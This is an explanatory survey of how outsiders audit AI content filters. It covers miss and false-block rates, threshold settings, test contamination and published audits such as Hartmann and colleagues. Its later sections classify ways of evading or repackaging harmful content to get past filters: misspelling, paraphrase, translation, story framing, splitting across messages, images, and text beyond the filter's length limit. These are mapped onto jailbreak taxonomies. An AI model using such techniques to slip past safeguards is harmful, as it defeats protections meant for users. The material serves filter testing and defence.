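# Independent auditing of deployed third-party content filters on AI systems

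## What content filters do and why outsiders test them

A content filter is software that checks text, images or other content against a policy and flags or blocks whatever breaks it. Companies also sell these filters as guardrails, safety guards or moderation APIs (application programming interfaces, which let one program call another). Many AI products rely on a third-party filter, made by a company other than the one that built the product. In an independent audit, people outside both companies send test material through the filter, count its mistakes and report them. Much of this work uses harmful material that someone has altered or put into another form, because a filter that catches the plain version may miss the altered one.

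### One request, from prompt to reply

The business-software company Infor built and runs a text-generation service that can use Anthropic's Claude to write answers and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, to filter content. According to Infor's *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints*, a programmer switches the filter on by setting one field to "true".

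AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes what happens to a request next. The filter checks the prompt in parallel against every policy the customer has configured. If a check fails, the user gets a refusal that the customer wrote in advance instead of a model response. If the prompt passes, the model answers and the filter checks the answer too. If the answer fails, the filter either replaces it with a similar prewritten message or masks the sensitive parts, such as a person's name. An answer that passes reaches the application unchanged.

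In Infor's sample reply, the message for the user is "Blocked due to policy violation." The reply's technical fields show that the prompt triggered the block, that the category was violence, and that the count of tokens (the units of text a model processes) was zero, which suggests that Claude did not process the request. Other products give the user even less. When Microsoft's filter blocks a prompt, the application receives a generic HTTP 400 error. When it blocks an answer, the application usually receives an empty one marked "content_filter". Microsoft leaves the application's programmers to decide what happens next.

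Agents and streaming both complicate testing. AI agents call outside tools on a user's behalf, which creates more places where harmful content can enter or leave. Microsoft therefore offers two more checkpoints for agents, both still in preview, which cover what the agent sends to a tool and what the tool sends back. With streaming, the answer appears piece by piece, but OpenAI returns its scores only once the whole answer exists. Redpanda is a data-infrastructure company that puts AWS's filter in front of other companies' models. Its *Agentic Data Plane* explains that Redpanda holds each batch of text until the filter clears it. If the filter blocks a batch, the caller has already received the earlier ones. If the filter fails to finish its check, Redpanda rejects the request, while OpenAI returns an error in place of the scores and the deployer has to decide whether to go on without them.

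### From score to block

Filters differ in what they return. OpenAI's moderation endpoint takes text or an image and returns an overall true-or-false flag, a flag for each category (such as harassment or self-harm), and a score between 0 and 1 for each category, with higher scores meaning more confidence that the category applies. OpenAI advises developers to treat these scores as signals for their own policy, not as decisions to block. Several categories, including harassment, work only on text and return 0 for an image without text. That 0 means the filter did not check the image for that category, but it is easy to mistake for a finding that the image is harmless.

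The simplest rule is to block an item *x* when its score *p(x)* is at or above a threshold *τ*. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a study of a filter called Jev, compares this rule at *τ* = 0.50 with a tiered one. The tiered rule blocks a prompt that scores 0.90 or more and sends one that scores below 0.30 to the model with no further check. For anything in between, the model writes an answer, and Jev scores that answer without the prompt and blocks it at 0.50 or more. A prompt that scores 0.60 is therefore blocked under the first rule but may well get an answer under the second, even though the filter is the same.

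Some vendors replace the number with a named setting, and the names do not agree. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a filter that grades its confidence that content is harmful. The filter from Microsoft grades how severe the harm is. Both offer "low", "medium" and "high":

| Setting | AWS: filter strength | Microsoft: severity threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Blocks only high-confidence harm | Flags low severity and above |
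| Medium | Blocks medium and high confidence | Flags medium severity and above |
| High | Blocks low, medium and high confidence | Flags only the most severe content |

"High" is therefore the strictest setting at AWS and the loosest at Microsoft. Microsoft's documentation confusingly labels the low setting "least restrictive" and the high one "most restrictive", the reverse of what its descriptions imply. Bifrost, a gateway product that connects to the same filter, calls the low setting the most strict. A deployer who relied on Microsoft's label alone could choose the weakest protection, believing it was the strongest.

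A filter's scores also need explaining. In the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer is puzzled that OpenAI's filter flagged an image for violence at a score of about 0.35, well below 0.5, and wonders whether to add a rule on top of the filter.

### Word lists, classifiers and models given a policy

The oldest design is a list of forbidden words. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) traces the field from searching for particular slurs, through classifiers trained on hand-labelled examples, to large language models that apply a platform's written rules. Word lists are still used as one layer among several. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) describes a ready-made profanity list and an option for customers to add their own words, and Microsoft's *What is Azure AI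 Content Safety?* describes much the same pairing. A list is fast and predictable, but it matches strings without regard to what a sentence means.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that to build a trained classifier, people collect thousands of examples, label each safe or unsafe under a policy, and train a model on the labeled examples. The classifier is never given the policy text, so it has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common. Such classifiers are fast and cheap to run, but they must be retrained when the policy changes.

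The newest filters take the policy as an input each time they classify content. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy along with the content and returns a classification and its reasoning, so a deployer can change the rules by editing a document. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better, and that the new models need a lot of time and computing power. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) report in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that filters built on language models are typically five to ten times slower than classifiers. Large operators therefore combine the two designs. OpenAI uses small classifiers to flag content in sensitive areas and a slower reasoning model to examine it. In some launches, this reasoning used up to 16 percent of the company's total computing.

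Filter designs overlap. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* introduced a filter that is derived from the language model GPT-4o but sorts content into fixed categories, as an ordinary classifier does.

Among commercial services on offer in late 2026 are OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which is free, Bedrock Guardrails, and Azure AI Content Safety, the technology behind the filter in Microsoft's AI platform, Foundry. Microsoft's product page now carries the heading *Foundry Safety*. Other filters are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained model and run it:

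- Llama Guard 4, from Meta, handles text and images. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* gives its output as "safe" or "unsafe", with the violated categories in the second case.
- gpt-oss-safeguard comes in a large and a small version, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* offers the large one for download.
- Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B, from NVIDIA, is a much smaller reasoning filter adapted from a Google model.

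Two older services are being shut down. Many academic studies relied on Perspective API, a toxicity scorer from Google's sister company Jigsaw. It will stay active only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Microsoft will retire Azure Content Moderator on March 15, 2027. After those dates, nobody will be able to repeat published tests of either service.

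### Vendor, deployer, user, auditor

The vendor chooses the filter's categories, trains its model and supplies updates. The deployer puts the filter into a product and chooses the settings. The user types the prompt and reads the reply. The auditor tries to examine the filter independently of all three.

These roles are clear in principle, but responsibility for a particular mistake is hard to assign because no single party controls all the choices that led to it. The vendor ships defaults, and the deployer may change them. Microsoft's filter for text models is set to medium by default, and only customers Microsoft has approved may switch detection off for models it sells directly. IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* tells deployers to experiment with sliders until they find settings that suit them, and one of the filters, Granite Guardian, is off by default. One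 group of settings can also override another. In Microsoft's example, a model and an agent built on it have different thresholds for violence. The agent's settings replace the model's entirely, and if they include no check on tool calls, violent content can pass between agent and tool unscanned.

Vendors also change their filters after deployment. AWS updates the models inside Bedrock Guardrails automatically. OpenAI plans continuous upgrades and warns that policies tied to particular scores may need recalibrating. A deployer can therefore choose a threshold and, months later, be running a different filter without having changed any code. If something harmful then gets through, the vendor can blame the deployer's threshold, and the deployer can blame the vendor's classifier. The user sees a one-line refusal or none at all, and usually cannot tell who made the filter or how it was configured.

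Vendors recommend that deployers test the filters themselves. AWS recommends that customers keep validating their guardrails. Microsoft trained and tested its text filter in eight languages (English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese), says quality may vary in others, and advises customers to run their own tests in every case. A company that makes a Polish or Hindi product can decide whether to run those tests, and it has no obvious reason to publish a bad result.

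A buyer cannot assume that "unsafe" means the same thing to every vendor. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of three guardrails on 257,210 sentences that four other filters, built to clean training data, had all left unflagged. Each guardrail called between 3,921 and 10,800 of them unsafe, roughly 1.5 to 4 percent, but for different reasons. Intellectual property and privacy made up 68.6 percent of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts. The largest groups for Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba, were non-violent illegal acts (24.0 percent) and politically sensitive topics (22.8 percent). Replacing one vendor's filter with another's can therefore change the policy as well as the software, and a deployer would be unlikely to learn that from either vendor alone. The figures do not establish which guardrail was right, and the audit tested sentences from training data rather than user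 prompts.

### The two errors

A filter can miss harm, or it can block something harmless. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, an audit of five commercial moderation APIs, call these under-moderation and over-moderation. As probabilities:

- miss rate = P(filter passes the item | the item is harmful)
- false positive rate = P(filter blocks the item | the item is harmless)

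A common failure is missing a hateful meme whose photograph and caption are each innocuous but offensive together. Microsoft acknowledges in *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users* that checking image and text separately can miss such combinations. Filters can also flag harmless content. In an April 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that a mathematics query was flagged for self-harm and violence because of the word "elimination".

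Raising a given filter's threshold can reduce false blocks but risks more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Kuamr and colleagues propose that any attempt to let less harm through must reduce usefulness, increase wrongful blocks or add delay, whatever the design. This is a much stronger claim, since a better filter might reduce both kinds of error at once, and they present it as a hypothesis to test. A filter that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero, so a miss rate is of little use without the matching false positive rate.

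### Evasion and repackaging

Both errors occur with ordinary material, but robustness audits also test material that someone has changed. Evasion means altering the surface of harmful content so that a filter misses it but a person or a model can still read it. Repackaging means putting the same harmful content or request in another form, such as a paraphrase, a translation, a story or an image of text. "Repackaging" is a working label, not an established term; papers use terms such as "semantic rewriting", "framing" or "smuggling", and many do not distinguish it from evasion. For example, Kuamr and colleagues group paraphrase, hypothetical framing and encoding under "obfuscation attacks".

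Surface changes and repackaged content need different repairs. A vendor can often undo a surface change before the filter scores the text. Repackaged content has no original surface to restore, so the filter has to recognise the meaning in its new form. Auditors measure the effect of both by the bypass rate, which is the share of items flagged in their original form that the filter clears after they are altered.

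### What makes a test an audit

Vendors publish their own test results. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives a figure for each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Each figure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, with 1 as a perfect score. A deployer can use these figures to compare categories, but not to work out how many harmful items get past the one threshold in use. The document is dated June 2, 2026, but the tests date from the filter's release in September 2024, and none of the results cover deliberately altered content. Vendors also choose which results to announce, as IBM did when its Granite Guardian models topped a new benchmark. Kuamr and colleagues compare rival products too, but they work for Enkrypt AI, whose own filter is among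 those tested, so they have a stake in the ranking even if their method is sound.

A bug hunter looks for one input that gets through the filter and may stop after finding it. The vendor can then fix that flaw, but the hunt yields no error rate because nobody counted the failed attempts or the harmless items that the filter blocked. Hartmann and colleagues define an audit as a systematic evaluation of what a model does and where it misbehaves. An audit needs a fixed body of test material and a count of both harmful items let through and harmless items blocked.

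An audit also has to separate the filter from the model behind it. Many language models refuse harmful requests themselves, so a refusal from a finished product may not come from the filter. Where the vendor permits, the auditor can test the filter alone. AWS, for example, lets customers submit text to Bedrock Guardrails without calling any model. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* reports results for the two layers separately. The model refused 196 of the 970 prompts sent directly to it. Of the 774 it answered, 481 (about half of the full set) had a Jev score of 0.90 or more, enough for an immediate block under the tiered rule. A test of the model alone would have counted those 481 as failures of the product, even though the filter would have blocked them.

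## Designing the test: access, policy and test material

An auditor who can test the filter apart from the model behind it still has to choose which version of the filter to test, what kind of access to use, which policy to judge it by and what material to send. Any of these choices can greatly change the measured error rates, even when the filter stays the same.

### Fixing the system under test

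The record of a test should name the product, its version, the dates, the cloud region and every setting. The region matters because a vendor may not update all its data centers at once. The version is often the hardest detail to supply. Hartmann and colleagues found that Amazon and Microsoft published a version number for the API but none for the model that classifies the content. Amazon's API version was dated November 2017, and the company could have replaced the model many times since then without changing it.

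If the vendor gives no model version, the auditor has to identify the filter by the dates of the test. Hartmann and colleagues ran their main experiments in March and April 2024 and repeated them in June and July with consistent results, so a large unannounced change in between is unlikely. Their last experiment ended in August 2024. OpenAI released a new moderation model the following month, so the audit's figures for OpenAI are for an older filter.

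The system being audited includes its settings too. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the chat filter AutoMod on the streaming service Twitch, defines a moderation system as a set of filters paired with a matching set of criteria, such as misogyny or disability. Each streamer switches on some of the criteria, and the system blocks a message if any active filter flags it. If a misogynistic message gets through because the streamer has the misogyny filter off, the filter has not failed.

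In filters built on language models, the wording of the instructions around the content is a less obvious setting. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested five open-weight filters on the same prompts, using seven instruction templates for each filter. The accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6 to 69.3 percent depending on the template, while that of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B varied by only one percentage point.

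The auditor also has to decide in advance how to count an output that is not a verdict. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B classified 49.9 percent of Young's harmful prompts correctly and let 12.5 percent through. The other 38 percent or so presumably produced outputs that Young's software could not read as either verdict. In 11.1 percent of its responses, the model replied substantively to the prompt instead of classifying it. The miss rate is therefore 12.5 percent if the deployer's software blocks every prompt that gets an unreadable output, and about 50 percent if it lets them all through.

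### What each kind of access can show

An auditor with black-box access can send inputs and see outputs, which is enough to measure error rates on chosen material and to prove that a weakness exists. For example, *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) reports that simple changes to images, made without any access to the models, reversed many decisions by three commercial image filters. Black-box access is much less useful for explaining why a filter fails, and it does not show how often such material appears in real use.

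How auditors access the system also limits what they can conclude. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that the API's controls could not reproduce what users got from the chatbot. Layers such as routing and post-processing sit between the model and the user, and outsiders cannot inspect them through either the API or the chatbot. The study concerns chatbots, but the same caution applies to filters. Testing a filter through the vendor's API supports claims about the filter as sold, but provides weaker evidence about a product that contains it.

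An auditor with access to scores can tell a poor filter from a poorly chosen threshold. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective API missed 75.4 percent of the hateful sentences in one dataset of veiled hate speech, but it flagged only 1.2 percent of the harmless sentences and had an AUC of 0.829. The filter ranked the sentences fairly well, and a lower threshold would have caught more of the hate. An auditor with only the verdicts would have seen the high miss rate, but not that a deployer could improve on it by changing the threshold.

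Several commercial filters, including Azure AI Content Safety and Bedrock Guardrails, returned no confidence scores, so *GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 filters on verdicts alone. Filters built on open language models do give token probabilities, which can serve as a score, but Kang and colleagues saw no clear evidence that these are calibrated. If they were, about 80 percent of items with a score of 0.8 would be harmful.

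An auditor who can download the model can keep a fixed copy, rerun the test years later, try any setting and examine the internal computation. Young tested ten downloadable filters and left out commercial APIs, whose terms of service restrict adversarial testing. Downloaded models do not come with their training data, so Young could not determine from them whether the filters had been trained on the test prompts.

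Auditors can also use logs to check a platform's claims about decisions it has already made. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) explains how such records can disprove a claim but cannot confirm it. Suppose a platform claims that 95 percent of its 100,000 removals were correct, so that at most 5,000 were wrong. If reviewers have already reversed 6,000, the claim is false, provided that the reviewers were right and the reversals come from the same 100,000 removals. If reviewers reversed only 2,000, the claim could still be false, because many users never appeal.

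Agarwal and colleagues also identify the tempting mistake of sounding an alarm whenever reversals exceed an audit's upper limit on the number of wrong removals. The audit calculates this limit from a random sample, with at most a 5 percent chance that it is too low. If the reviewers are right, reversals can never outnumber wrong removals, so the alarm can sound only when the limit is too low. That happens at most 5 percent of the time, however bad the filter is, so the alarm tests the audit rather than the moderation system. Agarwal and colleagues work at Meta, and their paper is theoretical, with no evaluation. Their method also concerns content that a platform acted on, so it cannot count what the filter missed.

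Outsiders rarely get logs. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to data from very large platforms, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that it did not cover Jigsaw, the maker of Perspective API, even though it covered Jigsaw's sister company, Google.

### Queries, time and money

Rate limits and prices constrain how large a black-box audit can be. In 2024, OpenAI allowed 25 free queries a second and Perspective API allowed one, so a million queries would have taken about 11 hours with OpenAI and about 12 days with Perspective. Microsoft charged $0.40 per thousand calls, or $400 for a million. Google and Amazon charged by length, and a million comments of 200 characters would have cost about $1,000 with Google and $200 with Amazon.

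These sums are small for a company, but they grow when an auditor repeats the test or studies each item closely. To estimate how much each word contributes to a score, Hartmann and colleagues had to send many versions of each sentence. This part of the audit took more than a million queries, and requests to Perspective API and Microsoft's filter ran continuously for two weeks, even though they tested only misclassified items from two datasets. They name cost as a main constraint and recommend methods that get more evidence from fewer queries.

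### Five commercial filters on the same texts

The full audit by Hartmann and colleagues used over five million queries to compare Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Perspective API. It covered hate speech in English and drew on four existing datasets:

- Civil Comments: 50,000 fairly long comments written by people, with mostly explicit hate.
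- HateXplain: 14,000 short posts written by people, also explicit.
- Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC): 33,000 texts by people, with implied hate and stereotypes.
- ToxiGen: 7,800 sentences, partly machine-generated, with implied hate and few slurs.

About half the items in each dataset were hateful and half were not.

The five filters return different categories, so their outputs were not directly comparable. Hartmann and colleagues collected every category score from each filter, selected the categories that best matched the dataset's definition of hate, and took the highest of those scores. The table gives the results for two of the datasets, in percent.

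| Filter | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hateful missed | SBIC: harmless flagged | SBIC: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5 | 8.1 | 12.9 | 25.1 |
| Google | 58.4 | 1.8 | 50.3 | 22.4 |
| Microsoft | 20.4 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 42.0 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 53.4 |
| Perspective API | 3.3 | 20.9 | 21.8 | 55.0 |

Google's filter missed very little in Civil Comments, but only because it flagged most of what it received. All five filters missed more when the hate was implied. The ToxiGen results show the same weakness, although OpenAI's published miss rate of 33.2 percent looks wrong. Its accuracy of 70.3 percent and false positive rate of 5.6 percent imply a miss rate of about 54 percent on a balanced set.

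Hartmann and colleagues also tested for bias against particular groups. They took sentences that mention a minority, replaced only the identity word with its majority counterpart (such as "gay" with "straight") and compared the scores. They used 25,738 pairs of artificial sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain. The method does not require anyone to judge whether a sentence is hateful, because only the identity word differs within a pair. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score in every filter, while words for Latin American people mostly scored lower than "white". OpenAI's filter showed the least bias overall.

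The word-by-word analysis gave similar results. Identity words such as "gay" and "jews" pushed harmless sentences over the threshold, while cheerful words such as "lucky" and "health" helped hateful sentences pass. Two of the researchers also read a sample of 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses. They found that the filters over-blocked neutral statements about minorities, descriptions of hateful events, replies that argue against hate, and slurs that a group has reclaimed. In the most extreme case, Google's filter flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

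Implied hate made up 19 to 28 percent of the misses, depending on the filter. The filters also missed unusual names for a group. Misspellings accounted for at most 3 percent of the misses, but this is weak evidence about evasion because the datasets were not built to test it.

### Matching the test to the policy

Whether a test item counts as harmful depends on the policy, so the auditor has to choose one. Kang and colleagues built GuardSet-X because earlier benchmarks often relied on improvised lists of risks. They gathered more than 150 policy documents from eight areas, including social media, finance, law and education, and used language models to extract over 1,000 rules from them. Models then wrote items that break each rule, along with harmless counterparts, more than 100,000 in all. An auditor using this set can trace each of a filter's errors back to a written rule.

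A filter should not fail a test for a category that its vendor never claimed to cover. On the finance items, which cover offenses such as insider trading and money laundering, Azure AI Content Safety and OpenAI's older text-only filter caught nothing, while IBM's Granite Guardian 3B caught 86 percent. Ranking the filters on these items makes the Microsoft and OpenAI products look useless, even though money laundering falls under none of the OpenAI categories that Hartmann and colleagues list, which cover harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence.

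The zeros also can't be attributed to policy mismatch alone. Kang and colleagues reworded the harmful finance requests to disguise their purpose before testing any filter, so some of the failures may come from the disguise. They also kept the filters' default settings. Bedrock Guardrails caught 53 percent of the same requests with those settings, but a bank using it could configure its own policies and might catch more.

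A fairer procedure is to assign each test item to one of the vendor's published categories or to none, and to compute the miss rate only on the items that have a category. The rest still matter to a bank that needs protection against fraud, so the auditor can report them separately as missing coverage. Reporting coverage next to the miss rate also shows when a vendor has improved its miss rate by claiming to cover less, because the coverage gap grows.

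The mapping is difficult when vendors do not define their terms. Hartmann and colleagues found no explanation of what counts as hate speech in the documentation from Amazon, Microsoft or OpenAI. Google's categories also include "Religion & belief" and "Health", which are subjects rather than harms. If the comparison included scores for these categories, a harmless sentence about Judaism could count as flagged merely because of its subject. That might explain part of Google's result on ToxiGen, although Hartmann and colleagues report that Google's false positive rate stayed high when they tried other configurations.

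### Harmless items and labels

Meta's Llama Guard 3 1B caught 44.6 percent of the harmful finance items in GuardSet-X but flagged roughly the same share of the harmless ones, so it did no better than chance. The share of harmless items flagged can be inferred from the filter's F1 score, because the set is balanced. That score, which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that were correct, was 46.9 out of 100. A test using only harmful items would not have shown that the filter failed to separate the two groups.

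The difficulty of the harmless items also matters. Young used 500 ordinary conversations, which a filter should pass easily. For much of GuardSet-X, a model created harmless items by slightly editing harmful ones, keeping the sensitive subject but making the purpose protective or educational. Ordinary conversations are better for estimating how often a typical user will run into a false block, while the edited items are better for testing whether the filter can tell a discussion of fraud from a request for help with it. A false positive rate measured on one kind of material cannot be compared with a rate measured on the other.

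Someone then has to decide the correct answer for each item. GuardSet-X bases the label on the instruction used to generate the item, so if a model was told to break a rule, its output is labelled harmful. This takes little effort at large scale, but the label is wrong whenever the model didn't follow the instruction. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image filters, describes a more careful check in which people see the image with the policy text and judge whether it breaks that policy, regardless of their personal views. In a separate task, reviewers also see the official answer and can mark it as wrong or ambiguous. Even with good labels, people often misjudged items when a small clause in the policy changed the correct answer.

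When a test item is mislabeled, a correct decision by the filter counts as an error. Hartmann and colleagues tried to prevent this by using only items on which at least three annotators agreed, which also removes some of the hardest cases. When they read the apparent misses, they still judged that 7 to 12 percent of them, depending on the filter, were not hateful, and they were unsure about another 12 to 18 percent. The two readers agreed only moderately well (Cohen's kappa was about 0.6, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

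Most benchmarks also record only "safe" or "unsafe", as *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for filters on reasoning models, points out. An auditor using these labels cannot tell whether a filter flagged an item for the right reason or because it contained the word "gay". *TRACE* adds the evidence for each judgement, so an auditor can check the filter's reason as well as its verdict.

### Test material that may be in the training data

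Public datasets let anyone repeat a test, but vendors can also train on them. A test set is contaminated if its items, or close copies of them, were in the filter's training data. A high score may then reflect memorization more than the ability to classify new content. Jigsaw reported AUC values of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective API on its own test data. Hartmann and colleagues got 0.972 on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw published, but only 0.702 to 0.829 on the other three datasets. The lower scores do not prove contamination, since the other datasets also contain different kinds of hate.

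In November 2025, Young tested ten open filters from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and others on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3 percent. It scored 91.0 percent on the public prompts but 33.8 percent on the new ones. Young concludes that benchmark results may mislead buyers and that performance on new material should be the main measure of a filter.

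The drop is strikingly large, but the two sets differ in their mix of harmless and harmful prompts as well as in novelty. The public part contains about 500 harmless conversations and 800 harmful prompts, while the new part has 10 harmless prompts and 135 harmful ones. A filter that lets nearly everything through will therefore score much better on the public part, even if it has memorized nothing.

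Young's published totals make it possible to estimate the results for harmful prompts alone. The share that Qwen3Guard-8B caught still falls, from about 90 percent of the public prompts to between 29 and 36 percent of the new ones, so the mix of harmful and harmless items does not explain its drop. Llama Guard 3 8B's published accuracy falls by 26.2 points, but it caught about 21 or 22 percent of the harmful public prompts and between 19 and 27 percent of the harmful new ones, so nearly all of its apparent decline comes from the harmless conversations.

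Difficulty is harder to separate from novelty. The study supplied the new prompts, and Young acknowledges that this may have favored styles expected to succeed. More than half of the new prompts presented a harmful request as research or ordinary business. Across all the filters, the error rate was 96.8 percent on the business prompts, against 8.9 to 27.8 percent on the plainly harmful requests in the public benchmark JailbreakBench. But the filters also misclassified more than half of the prompts in two other public collections, which contain real attempts to get around a model's safeguards. If public prompts can be that hard, the type of prompt must account for some of the difference. The estimates also have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points because there were only 145 new prompts.

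Young's advice on choosing a filter has a related weakness. Young suggests Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and Llama Guard 3 1B for deployers who expect new attacks, because their accuracy fell least. But both misjudged about a third of the harmless prompts, which barely lowers accuracy on a set with only 10 of them. A filter that blocked everything would have scored 93 percent on the new set. A small drop can also mean that the filter wasn't very accurate on the public prompts to begin with.

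The study shows that a high score on public prompts does not guarantee a high score elsewhere, but as Young says, it cannot show that memorization caused the gap. A better test would pair each public prompt with a new one of the same type and difficulty, preferably written by someone who does not know how the filters performed. If accuracy were still lower on the new prompts, contamination would be a much more likely explanation.

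*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop. The small classifier protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 score on a test set that overlapped with public data but scored zero on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. *GuardNet* attributes the drop to contamination, but a similar doubt applies. The classifier is designed to detect prompt injection, meaning instructions planted to take control of a model, and the JailbreakBench prompts are mostly plain requests. It could reasonably pass a harmful request that contains no injection, so policy mismatch may explain much of the drop.

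Young's study treats JailbreakBench as public material, while *GuardNet* treats it as unseen. Both can be right, because whether a test set is new to a filter depends on when the vendor trained the filter. An auditor should therefore record the filter's version and the date each test item became public, and keep some items private for later tests.

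## Types of evasion and repackaging

An auditor who writes new test items also has to decide how to alter them. One way to sort the alterations is by what they change in the content and which part of the filter's work they make harder. A filter has to read the input, recognize what it means, apply the policy to that meaning and, in a conversation, take earlier messages into account. The table illustrates seven classes with an imaginary filter whose only rule is to block any message that reveals that Priya's surprise party is on Saturday.

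| What changes | Harmless illustration | Part of the filter's work that gets harder |
|---|---|---|
| Surface form | The message misspells "Saturday" | Reading the input |
| Wording | It calls the date "the day before Sunday" | Recognizing the meaning |
| Language or dialect | It gives the date in Italian | Recognizing the meaning |
| Frame or stated purpose | It puts the real date into a short story | Applying the policy |
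| Number of messages | One message mentions the party and a later one names the day | Using earlier messages |
| Medium | It is a photograph of the invitation | Reading the input |
| What the filter and the model each read | The date comes late in a long message, after the filter has stopped reading | Reading the input |

Evasion changes the surface form of content, while repackaging changes its wording, language, frame or medium. Neither term fits well when content is split over several messages. They also fit poorly when the filter and the model don't read the same thing, because the content itself may be unaltered.

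### Why filters fail and what a fair test holds constant

A word list misses a misspelled word because the string no longer matches. A trained classifier can miss it too, because the misspelling breaks the word into pieces that rarely appeared in its training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a similar weakness in language models called "mismatched generalization", in which an input falls outside what safety training covered but inside what the model can understand. A fair test of surface changes keeps the words and their order the same. The auditor also records how much of the text changed, because heavy damage can make it unreadable to anyone.

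Paraphrase works against filters that have learned to associate particular words with harm. It counts as evasion only if the new wording conveys the same information in the same detail. "Sometime in the next few weeks" reveals much less than "Saturday", so a filter may be right to pass the vaguer message.

Translation exposes gaps in a filter's training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open-weight prompt filter from the company Astroware AI, describes early tests in which the filter missed translated harmful prompts far more often than English ones. The developers also found that language models tend to translate slang and terse requests into polished, formal prose, so they had the model identify the original tone before translating and then preserve it. An auditor who skips this step cannot tell whether the filter missed a prompt because of its language or its formality.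 For the same reason, prompts in a dialect need a writer who uses it.

Frames are harder to judge because a stated purpose sometimes should change the verdict. A story about a party reveals as much as the plain message if it includes Priya's name and the real date, but it reveals nothing if the party just happens to fall on a Saturday. The auditor should therefore keep the usable information constant and change only the purpose or setting.

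A filter that judges each message alone has difficulty detecting harm spread over several messages. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, point out that the intent may become explicit only late in a conversation, after a series of messages that each look harmless. To check whether splitting the content caused a miss, the auditor can send the same content in one message. If the filter misses that too, the splitting was not the problem. The auditor also needs to know how much of the conversation the product passes to the filter.

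With a photograph or a recording, the filter may first have to extract the words, and any mistake in extraction carries over into the verdict. The auditor can test for this by sending the same words as plain text. If the filter flags the text but passes the picture, it can classify the content but failed to extract it from the picture. The auditor should also check that the vendor offers that category for images.

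A filter and the model behind it often process different text because their length limits differ. *HaloGuard 1.0* was trained on inputs of at most 1,200 tokens, and its developers say that most filters of this kind have a fixed limit of 1,024 or 2,048. The model may process far more, so if the filter cuts off the rest, the model acts on text the filter has not checked. A fair test sends identical input to both and records how much of it each one processed.

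The developers' remedy is to divide a long text into overlapping windows, check each one and flag the whole text if any window looks unsafe. This takes more computing, about four passes for a 10,000-token text in their example, and creates more chances to flag harmless text by mistake. If a filter wrongly flags 4.3 percent of harmless windows and its errors are independent, it will flag about 16 percent of harmless texts that fill four windows. The real increase is probably smaller because overlapping windows share text, but an auditor should still measure false positives on long inputs separately.

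### How published taxonomies divide the same ground

Giarrusso and colleagues sort jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to ignore its safeguards) into seven families by how they work on the model. NIST's list of prompting techniques has a different structure. The closest matches are:

| Class | Giarrusso and colleagues | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Surface form | Encoding and obfuscation | Special encoding; character transformation |
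| Wording | Encoding and obfuscation | Word transformation |
| Language or dialect | Encoding and obfuscation | Prompt-level transformation |
| Frame or stated purpose | Mainly impersonation and fictional scenarios | Competing objectives, which include role-play |
| Number of messages | Data poisoning | Automated red teaming |
| Medium | Encoding and obfuscation | Outside the list of prompting techniques |
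| What the filter and the model each read | Partly cognitive overload | No close match |

The sources disagree most clearly about how to classify translation. Giarrusso and colleagues place less common languages under "linguistic encoding", alongside emojis and computer encodings, but track less common languages as a separate case. Vassilev and colleagues separate translation from encoding and describe it as a change to the whole prompt. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, groups multiple languages and encodings in one example of an attack in its 2025 list of risks.

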